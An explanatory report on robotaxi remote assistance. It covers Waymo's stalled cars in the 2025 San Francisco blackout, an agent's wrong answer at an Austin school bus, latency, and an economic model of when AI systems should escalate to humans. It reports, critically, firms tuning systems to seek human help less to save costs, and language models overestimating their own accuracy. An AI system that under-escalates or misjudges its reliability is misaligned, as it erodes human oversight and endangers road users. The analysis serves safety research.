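But requests may take longer than 30 seconds to handle. Waymo's agents stay with a request until the car has acted, and a car in gridlock may be unable to act. If each request takes five minutes, the same 70 people can answer only 840 an hour. Late answers leave more cars standing in the road, which makes the traffic worse and keeps agents occupied for longer.

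### The San Francisco power failure

The power failure of December 20, 2025, was an emergency of this kind. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and Waymo's cars were left waiting for answers at dark intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written a few days later, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day while a backlog of requests built up.

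People had to move at least 63 of the robotaxis by hand. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the agency confuses stops with cars. There were nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and roughly 830 cars in the area.

The number of dark signals alone does not explain the delays. If each of 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled the roughly 58 hours of work in 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a much longer period. Waymo may have had fewer agents on duty in December, or few who could answer this type of question. It seems at least as likely that requests took much longer than usual because traffic was barely moving.

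The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests a further reason in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if a company handles each request separately. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and argues that they can lengthen delays by more than the staff shortage would explain. Smith was speculating at the time, but Waymo's later account of a backlog fits this.

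City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie tried the company's executives instead and reached them almost at once, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests slowed both its hotline and its answers to its cars. But with 70 agents each finishing a request every five minutes, one becomes free about every four seconds, so a shortage of agents cannot explain a 53-minute wait if emergency calls go first. Either Waymo did not give the hotline priority, or only a small group could answer it. Waymo has since set up a system to rank urgent problems.

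Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, told Fortune that the fault appeared to lie in Waymo's operations rather than in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo told the city that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. The point about the estimates is fair, but wanting passengers to reach their destinations does not explain why Waymo kept accepting new rides.

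Suspending service sooner would have cost Waymo little. At its average rate in February 2026, 830 cars provide about 660 rides an hour. If a ride brings in $20, each hour of suspension costs about $13,000 in fares.

### Who paid for the labor?

Waymo paid its agents and the staff who collected its cars, and it lost fares when it suspended service. San Francisco paid the dispatchers who waited on hold and the emergency workers who dealt with stranded cars. There appears to be no public record of Waymo reimbursing the city.

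It is unclear how many cars the city moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of its emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that city responders had become "a default roadside assistance" and had moved many of the cars. SFCTA mentions at least two that first responders removed. First responders also dealt with cars that did not need towing. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a robotaxi entered an area it was supposed to avoid at one fire, and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

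Even if all 31 hotline calls had lasted 53 minutes, they would have taken only 27 hours of dispatchers' time, or about $1,600 in wages at an assumed $60 an hour. The delays to emergency crews were far more serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The stops also delayed other road users. If each of the 1,593 stops held up ten people for two minutes, those people lost about 530 hours in total. The real number could be much higher or lower, since some cars stopped for longer and others may have been out of the way. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

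Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. That description seems right for that night, at least. Some public help for robotaxis is normal, since cities also send crews to help human drivers whose cars break down. But human drivers don't need to phone anyone to cross a dark intersection, and hundreds of them seldom get stuck for the same reason on the same evening.

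Waymo could have avoided some of these costs by having more agents, but the agents added for a rare emergency would be idle nearly all the time. Handling 12,600 requests an hour takes at least 105 agents. At $30 an hour, keeping the extra 35 on duty all year would cost about $9 million, or 4.4 cents a mile. Calling in trained staff when needed, or suspending service early, would be cheaper. Waymo has instead changed its software so that cars send fewer of these requests in a large power failure.

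At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency, and participants discussed paying companies such as DoorDash to send people to stranded cars. If an earthquake knocked out the mobile network, extra remote agents, whether already on shift or called in, would not help because the cars could not reach them. People would have to go to any car that could not clear the road by itself.

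City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars. Waymo would not say when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

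## How reliable are the remote operators' answers?

No robotaxi company publishes how often its remote staff are wrong. At least one wrong answer, and probably two, sent Waymo cars past a signal to stop. Tesla staff have crashed five robotaxis while driving them remotely. None of these cases appears to have caused a serious injury. The companies cite a car's ability to reject bad advice as their main safeguard, but these cases show that it does not protect against every kind of mistake.

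### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

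This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. Poor visibility is an unlikely reason, because it was daylight and the weather was clear. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent answered, which may have led the agent to think the bus was not loading. The agent may also have hurried, since Waymo grades handling time.

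The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned whether this agent had a US driver's license and asked whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. But according to the NTSB page it cites, the agent was in Novi, Michigan, where someone doing this work very probably has a US license. Waymo's US centers also have its fastest connections. The case is a reason to worry about Waymo's remote answers in general, but it is not evidence that agents in the Philippines give worse ones.

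Remote agents' mistakes may explain only a few of Waymo's problems with school buses. In December 2025 the company filed a recall over software that could cause its cars to pass stopped buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened a new query in November 2026 and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished updating the software, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The number of those incidents that involved a remote agent does not appear to be public.

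### Which advice can a car reject?

Some of the companies' promises that their cars will refuse dangerous advice are narrower than they seem. In the collection of letters that begins with Interiano's, Waymo says its system is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe", and Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path. Zoox goes further, saying its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

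*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) separates help with planning from help with perception. In planning, the operator marks points for the vehicle to follow, and the vehicle checks the path before using it. In perception, the operator corrects the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, for example by telling it to ignore a false detection.

Like the car that asked about the empty bag, the car in Austin needed help with perception, so it had little to check the answer against. The lane ahead may well have been clear, but a child could have stepped into it, and an obstacle check would have detected the child only once they were in the road.

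In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco moved forward against a red light, and a moped rider fell and slid in front of it without touching it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the car's move to an incorrect command from a remote operator.

In slides from 2026, Koopman wrote "Apparently not for school buses" in response to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice. His reply is fair if the claim covers all bad advice, but it doesn't show that the cars would follow a path into an obstacle.

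A car could guard against wrong answers by weighing them against its own evidence. Suppose its cameras put the chance that a bus's signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After an agent answers "No", the chance is (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99), or about 1.5%. If the cameras had put the chance at 99%, the same answer would lower it only to 50%, and the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. Either the camera evidence in Waymo's case was quite uncertain, or the car gave the agent's answer too much weight.

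A second agent would help if the first had clicked the wrong button by accident, but would help less if the video was misleading, because both agents could then make the same mistake.

MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, recommends that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. As Waymo stresses, its agents play no part in avoiding collisions in real time, but whether to pass a loading school bus is also a safety decision.

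Even very accurate agents could make many mistakes at Waymo's scale. If 70 agents each answered 60 requests an hour, the upper estimate used earlier, they would give about 100,000 answers a day. At 99.9% accuracy, about 100 of those would be wrong. Many of the errors would concern minor questions, such as whether a back seat is clean. Waymo presumably knows the real error rate from grading its agents.

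### How much does delay matter?

One-way latency is the time information takes to travel between the car and the agent. It excludes the wait for a free agent and the agent's thinking time. The companies gave Markey's staff the following figures.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
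| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Latency matters most in remote driving because the driver sees the road after a delay and each command takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 35 mph travels about 15 feet during the two delays, not counting the driver's reaction time. With 250 milliseconds each way, it travels about 26 feet. Latency matters less when a car has stopped to wait for an operator's answer, because it isn't moving during the delays and its own software can brake if someone steps out after it sets off.

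In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a small robot remotely at different delays. The reported statistics imply ten participants and six delay settings. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds of delay. Above 400 milliseconds, participants stopped slowing down, but their accuracy kept getting worse.

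*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested remote driving over a mobile network and found that the vehicle could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond to a steering command. Part of that delay came from the steering system, so a faster network would not eliminate it. The researchers judged their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). They analyzed about 250 seconds of driving, so that threshold is a rough guide, but it is consistent with Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving.

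Averages also don't show how much the delay varies. Earlier studies cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) indicate that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing. A regulator may therefore learn more from May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds than from its typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds.

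Markey's staff found no research or federal standard on how much latency is dangerous for remote advice. They argue that Waymo's overseas latency, which is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency, undermines the company's claim that physical distance matters less than the network. Distance does add latency, since a signal in optical fiber takes about 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 kilometers between the Philippines and the western United States. That could explain about half of the gap.

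The time spent waiting for an agent and looking at the scene matters much more than this gap, because a bus can switch on its signals or a pedestrian can start to cross in the meantime. In Austin, the bus appears to have had its signals on before the car sent its question, so ordinary latency cannot explain the "No", although frozen video could.

### How well do people understand a scene on video?

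Operators need what researchers call situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that this is hard from a distance because the operator sees only what the sensors and the screen show, after a delay. The paper cites earlier research in which people who relied on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

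Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten participants eight videos of driving on four types of road. When each video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what could happen next. The resulting catalog of what people notice could help in designing a test for agents, but the study was not designed to measure how quickly an agent can answer a question. Its participants had also watched the scene develop, whereas a robotaxi agent may join after the car has stopped.

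No public experiment appears to measure how long working robotaxi agents take to understand a scene or how often they misunderstand it. The companies could measure both. Waymo, for example, already trains agents on replays of real events, so it could mix replays with known answers into their normal work. It also tests applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition, which addresses some of the difficulties researchers have found.

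### Do agents agree too easily?

Cars from Motional and May Mobility can propose a plan for an agent to approve. This saves time, but an agent who sees good plans all day may start to approve them without looking closely.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) is the experiment closest to this question. Its participants helped simulated cars past road works on a German highway, sometimes with several requests arriving at once. They gave their highest ratings to choosing among paths the system suggested. But the suggestions always included a correct path, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice if every option was wrong.

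The problem would not show up in an agent's approval rate either. Suppose 2 of every 100 proposed plans are wrong. An agent who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. An agent who approves every good plan and rejects 90% of the bad ones has an approval rate of 98.2%. The rates differ by only 1.8 percentage points, but the first agent approves ten times as many bad plans.

Even an agent who is busy enough to stay alert may rarely get a question where the usual answer is wrong. If the usual answer is right 199 times out of 200, an agent who gives it out of habit is 99.5% accurate but misses every dangerous case. No public experiment appears to have tested robotaxi agents for this habit. Tesla says its software detects inattentive operators, but it may not catch someone who is looking at the screen and clicking from habit.

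### Crashes involving remote staff

Tesla has reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote employee was driving.

| Date | Place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Car went up a curb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Car hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Car hit a hidden tree stump while leaving a dead-end road | 2 mph |
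| August 2026 | Dallas | Car touched a parked SUV while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Car hit a dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The details of the first three come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The only reported injuries were minor ones to the safety monitor in the July 2025 car, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. Tesla's speed limit probably helped keep the harm small.

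In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, Lambert (2026) describes the two August crashes and correctly notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. These reports leave out the takeovers that went well, so they don't show how often takeovers fail. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but much less so in 10,000, and Tesla does not disclose the total. Its operators also take over in awkward places, such as a narrow gap beside a truck, where any driver is more likely to scrape something.

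*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla had disclosed a total of 43 robotaxi crashes by late November. The newsletter also found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox mentioned a remote driver at the time of the crash. Neither company uses remote driving, so this is expected, and it does not show how often their agents give bad advice.

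The reports are also easy to misread. In two of Tesla's five cases, only the written narrative mentions a remote operator, not the field for the type of driver, and Tesla kept all its narratives confidential until May 2026. A remote agent can also appear in a crash report without having contributed to the crash. After a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

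Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none. Tesla skipped the question, although two of its five crashes had already happened. Waymo called the information confidential five weeks after its car passed the school bus in Austin. There was no crash that morning, so a search of crash reports would not find the incident.

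## When should a system ask for help, and why might a firm set it to ask less?

A system should ask a person for help when the answer is likely to prevent more harm than it costs to get. A firm that pays the full cost of asking but only part of the cost of mistakes has a reason to set its system to ask less often than it should. The losses from this can be small when help is cheap, and some firms instead have reasons to make their systems ask too often.

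### The basic rule

Suppose a system is about to make a decision. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong, and *q* the chance that a person would be wrong if asked. A wrong decision does *L* dollars of harm. Asking costs *c* dollars, including the person's time and the delay.

If the system acts alone, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the expected harm is *q* × *L*, and somebody also has to pay *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *c*. Dividing by *L* gives

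*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If asking costs $0.50, a mistake does $1,000 of harm and people are wrong 0.1% of the time, the threshold is 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%, so the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds about 1 in 670.

Both *p* and *q* refer to the case at hand. An agent who is right 99.9% of the time overall may do much worse when asked about a half-hidden school bus, and the system should use the worse figure for that question. The rule leaves out the option of doing nothing, which is sometimes the best choice for a robotaxi that has stopped and isn't blocking anyone.

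### If the firm bears only part of the harm

If the firm that sets the threshold bears only a share *s* of the harm, it compares *psL* with *qsL* + *c*, so its threshold is *q* + *c*/(*sL*). A firm that bears a fifth of the harm in the example will set its threshold at 0.1% + 0.25% = 0.35%. Cases with *p* between 0.15% and 0.35% are under-escalated, because the system decides them alone but would ask for help if the firm bore all the harm.

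A system might have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If it acts alone, the expected harm is $3. If it asks for help, the expected harm falls to $1 and the request costs 50 cents, for a total of $1.50. The firm bears 60 cents of the cost if the system acts alone and 70 cents if it asks. Not asking therefore saves the firm 10 cents but raises the total cost, including the firm's share, by $1.50.

The average loss from each under-escalated case cannot exceed *c*/*s* − *c*, which is $2 in this example. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the harm, *L*, because a larger *L* also makes the firm more careful. Thirty seconds of a robotaxi agent's time costs about 25 cents at $30 an hour, so if delay adds little cost, wages alone give a company that bears a fifth of the harm only a weak reason to cut requests. If the helper is instead a lawyer who charges $400 an hour and needs ten minutes, the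 average net loss from each avoided request could be as high as $267 at the same one-fifth share.

The firm makes the wrong choice because it bears different shares of the two costs. If it also bore only a fifth of the cost of asking, the shares would cancel and it would choose 0.15% again. This matters for robotaxis because other drivers bear some of the cost of asking when a car blocks a lane while waiting for an answer.

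A firm might not bear all the harm it causes, mainly because some victims never sue or because the firm cannot pay. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) treats these two reasons separately. The first probably matters most for small harms spread over many people, since a driver who loses two minutes behind a stopped robotaxi is not going to hire a lawyer.

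A firm has less reason to make its system ask for help if it couldn't pay for the large harms that asking might prevent. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. A firm with $10 million that causes $100 million of harm pays at most a tenth of it, and would choose the same threshold for asking for help if the harm were $200 million. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could pay for almost any crash, but many smaller companies could not. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, since their providers are often young companies with limited funds, and many also limit their liability in their terms of service. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong empirical evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental liability.

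### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The simplest version of the rule comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which studied pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes the result as abstaining when the expected loss from classifying an item exceeds the cost of rejecting it. In the notation used here, the system should ask when *p* > *c*/*L*. Chow's rule has no *q*, so it fits cases where the person asked never makes mistakes, or where their mistakes cost the same on average in every case.

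Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced Chow's fixed penalty for passing on a case with the person's expected error in that case, and called the result "learning to defer". They train a model both to make a prediction and to decide whether to pass the case on, and they judge it by the combined accuracy of the model and the person. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognizing a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide, even when its confidence is low.

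Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes are equally bad and asking is free, a system should defer to a person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. Their method can also include a cost for each request.

Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train a model first and choose the threshold for asking for help afterward. Suppose an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model is too simple to learn both groups. A model trained on everyone may do badly on both. If it learns only the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert, the two together can do much better. The system's chance of error therefore depends partly on how much human help its designers expected. A firm that plans for very little help may build a different model and also set a higher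 threshold.

Later work, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews, extends the method to several experts. A robotaxi company could use the same idea to choose between an ordinary agent and a specialist by calculating *q* + *c*/*L* for each and picking the lower total. It would need to know how often each group is wrong about each type of question.

The helper can also be another AI model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives almost the same threshold for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. If consulting the larger model costs a fraction of a cent, it makes sense to do so very often. A firm that puts a larger model between its system and its staff may report far fewer human interventions even though its system asks for help as often as before.

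### When the people are busy

So far *c* has been fixed, but when every agent is busy, a new request also delays the requests behind it. If that delay costs *k*, the threshold becomes *q* + (*c* + *k*)/*L*. In the example, a *k* of $1 raises the best threshold from 0.15% to 0.25%.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a practical rule for when software should send a post to a human reviewer. In the paper's model, the software can identify a post's type, but only a reviewer can tell whether the post is harmful. For each type, the software estimates the average harm its own best guess would cause over the time that people will be viewing the post. It multiplies this estimate by a scaling factor and sends the post to a reviewer only if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If the scaled harm is 20, for example, it sends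 the post only if no more than 20 posts of that type are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with two extremes in a setting where one post arrives per period and a reviewer takes two periods, on average, to check one. If the software decides everything, the reviewer has nothing to do. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue keeps growing, and eventually people have stopped viewing posts by the time the reviewer reaches them. A fixed threshold can do just as badly when the number of posts or reviewers changes. A later paper, *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), addresses the problem that the harm from a delay depends on how many people will view the post, which the platform cannot know in advance.

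Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that the best threshold rises as the backlog grows. When the software becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also show that adjusting the threshold is not enough when cases that are too risky to automate arrive faster than people can handle them. The firm then has to accept either unsafe decisions or a queue that keeps growing until it hires more people or takes on fewer cases.

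A queue is often longest when the cases in it are riskiest. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check drafts written by AI. In one numerical example, as risky drafts become more common and add to the reviewers' work, the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewers then pass a draft with a 25% chance of error unchecked, which they would have checked before.

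Raising the threshold in a busy period can therefore be the best policy available, even for a firm that bears all the harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant booking company that uses AI customer-service agents whose escalation thresholds can change when staffing is tight.

But the firm also decides how many people to hire. If it hires too few, *k* is high nearly all the time, and engineers who set the threshold correctly for that *k* will still produce a system that rarely asks for help. Someone who inspected only the threshold would find nothing wrong. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats the escalation rule and the staffing level as a single decision. It also requires a system to refuse an action by default if nobody can review the action while it can still be undone.

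### Other pressures on the threshold

Several other pressures can raise or lower a firm's threshold. The table applies some of them, one at a time, to the firm that bears a fifth of the harm.

| Change to the example | Best threshold | Firm's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| Each request also costs the firm 50 cents in lost investor confidence | 0.15% | 0.60% |
| Asking costs 10 cents instead of 50 | 0.11% | 0.15% |
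| Each answer is worth 30 cents as training data | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| Mistakes cost the firm five times the harm they do, instead of a fifth | 0.15% | 0.11% |

If investors treat interventions as a sign of immature technology, each request hurts the firm's standing with them as well as taking up an agent's time. The harm depends on which interventions the firm reports. Aurora's *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* uses an "Autonomy Performance Indicator", the share of miles its trucks covered without support from a person in the vehicle or elsewhere on site. Miles with remote input count as successes, as do miles on which a truck received support that Aurora later judged unnecessary. Excluding the first two weeks of the quarter, 88% of loads scored 100%. Aurora's *1Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gave a figure of 95% for the next quarter as evidence of strong performance on the road. This measure gives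 Aurora a reason to replace on-site help with remote help, but no reason to cut remote requests. A measure that counted every request would put much more pressure on the firm to make its system ask less.

The rule works only if the system estimates its own chance of error accurately. If it estimates 0.1% when the true chance is 0.6%, it never asks for help, and each case costs $4.50 more than it should. That is more than twice the largest loss per case that the firm's poor incentive could cause in the original example. Shaikh also finds that the avoidable cost depends mainly on how accurate these estimates are.

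In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

The models also differed widely in how cautious they were. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its predictions were about 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed about 91% accuracy. A firm that replaces one model with another could therefore change its threshold without meaning to. Newer models may be better at this, but a firm would have to test them.

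Training fixed much of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to work through the costs explicitly, and it then made the right choice in all but one case when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it was right about 84% of the time. Teaching a model to weigh the costs seems much easier than teaching it to judge how likely it is to be wrong.

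A firm also has to pay to check the estimates. A system with a 0.15% chance of error makes about 15 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and one with a 0.35% chance makes about 35. Somebody has to find those mistakes to tell the two systems apart. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm gets only a fifth of the benefit of checking.

A firm may not notice the harm from asking less if that harm is rare or appears late. Suppose a mistake does $1 million of harm, and asking for help lowers the chance of one by 1 in 200,000. Each request then prevents $5 of expected harm and costs 50 cents. A manager who eliminates 20,000 such requests saves $10,000 and causes $100,000 of expected harm, but nine times out of ten no accident follows, so the decision will usually look like a success. Other harms take years to appear. If an AI legal service drafts a faulty will, the family may not discover the mistake until the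 client dies, by which time the company may have closed.

**Liability, reputation and permits.** A firm can also lose far more from an accident than the victims do. Cruise grounded its whole fleet after one serious collision. A firm that expects to lose its permit or customers after an accident may set its system to ask for help more often than the basic rule recommends, as in the last row of the table. This pressure is strongest when the harm is visible and outsiders can trace it to the firm. It is much weaker for a platform that leaves up a hateful post.

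Hiring agents abroad at lower wages brings the firm's threshold for asking closer to the best one. In the example, when the cost of asking falls from 50 cents to 10, the gap between the two thresholds shrinks from 0.2 percentage points to 0.04. This assumes that the cheaper agents are as accurate and as fast.

**Training value.** An answer that helps train the system is useful to the firm even if it does little for the case at hand. Lykouris and Weng describe what can happen when software doesn't account for this. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software starts with no information about videos. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer text queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. The software therefore never learns that nearly all videos are harmful, and it leaves them up. Their solution is to give priority to one post at a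 time whose label would be especially useful for training.

Some mistakes create repair work for the firm, often for the same people who could have prevented them. Bartolucci and Vivo include the cost of this work in their model. For example, a warehouse that processes its own returns will have more of them to handle fairly soon if its system asks for help too rarely, even if nobody sues.

### When asking too often does harm

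The most direct harm comes from asking someone who is more likely to be wrong than the system, as with the doctor in the melanoma example. A firm might do this deliberately to collect training data. If the firm paid 50 cents for each answer, gained 60 cents of value from it, and bore a fifth of the harm, its threshold would fall to 0.05%, below the person's error rate of 0.1%. The firm could avoid the harm by recording these answers without letting the system act on them.

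Unnecessary requests also delay the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues studied several AI agents that share one person. They found that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, because the right choice depends on what the other agents are waiting for. Their method compares tasks in pairs. In simulations with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% relative to three standard rules.

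Asking early is different from asking too often. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent keeps working. The agent can then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, as Waymo says its cars usually do.

Frequent easy questions may also encourage agents to answer out of habit. If this raised their error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the best threshold in the example would rise from 0.15% to 0.25%. Requests between those two thresholds would then do more harm than good.

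Finally, asking can harm the person who answers. A moderator may suffer from reviewing a violent video, and the platform may not pay for that harm. Any dollar figure for it is arbitrary, but suppose it is $2 per video. The full cost of asking is then $2.50, and the best threshold is 0.35%. A platform that ignored the harm to moderators but bore all the harm from wrong decisions would choose 0.15% and show its moderators too many violent videos. If it instead bore only a fifth of the harm from wrong decisions, it would happen to choose the best threshold, 0.35%.

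## Do autonomous systems ask for help too rarely in practice?

Some autonomous systems ask for help too rarely, but public evidence seldom shows that the cost of help is the reason. Convincing evidence would have to show that a system asked less because of cost or a staff shortage, rather than because it performed better, and that harm followed. Customer service bots come closest to meeting this standard. Waymo reduced its cars' requests for help partly because its agents could not keep up, but no harm from that change has become public. Its cars did enter closed freeway lanes in 2026, but probably because they failed to recognize the closures.

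### Waymo's confirmation checks

During the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo's cars asked remote agents to confirm that they could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out, and the agents fell behind. A few days later, Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them "to match our current scale". It would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross "more decisively".

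The cars may need to ask for help less often because they now have information about power outages. Suppose that on a normal day 1 in 1,000 traffic signals is dark, and that a car's cameras miss a working light 1 time in 10,000. When the cameras see no light, there is still a 9% chance that the signal is working. The car should ask, because the light could be red. In a neighborhood where nine in ten signals have lost power, the chance that the signal is working when the cameras see no light is only about 1 in 90,000. A car with outage information can skip the question there without taking a greater risk.

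But the phrase "current scale" suggests that capacity also mattered. A larger fleet sends more requests at once, but it doesn't make any one car more likely to misjudge an intersection. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to about 4,488 in November, judging by the recall figures in CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). If each car requested help as often as before, Waymo would need almost 50% more agents.

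Information about an outage also covers only part of what the agents were checking. Waymo told California's regulator that agents verify whether it is "safe and appropriate to proceed", which depends on traffic and pedestrians as well as the signal. Outage data doesn't show whether the driver on the car's left will stop. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections that day, which made the judgment harder.

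Even if capacity was the main reason, the change may have been right. Each car that waited for an answer could block an intersection, and in Wang and Rachev's model, a system should ask less when the queue is long. Waymo did not mention a crash at a dark signal in either of its accounts of that day. In its filing, it said its cars had confidently recognized dead signals in the vast majority of cases. If so, many of the requests were probably unnecessary.

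Waymo could instead have kept the checks and hired more agents. At the city's hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood referred to the company's commitments to expand its staff, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In its filing, Waymo cited a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. They help the company manage a crisis, but Waymo doesn't say there that they answer cars' requests for help. Without a newer count of remote agents, outsiders can't tell how much of the extra work Waymo handled by hiring.

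Another option is to make waiting less harmful. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. If a car could pull over before asking for help, a slow answer would inconvenience far fewer people, and Waymo could let its cars ask more often. This would not help a car already in the middle of an intersection.

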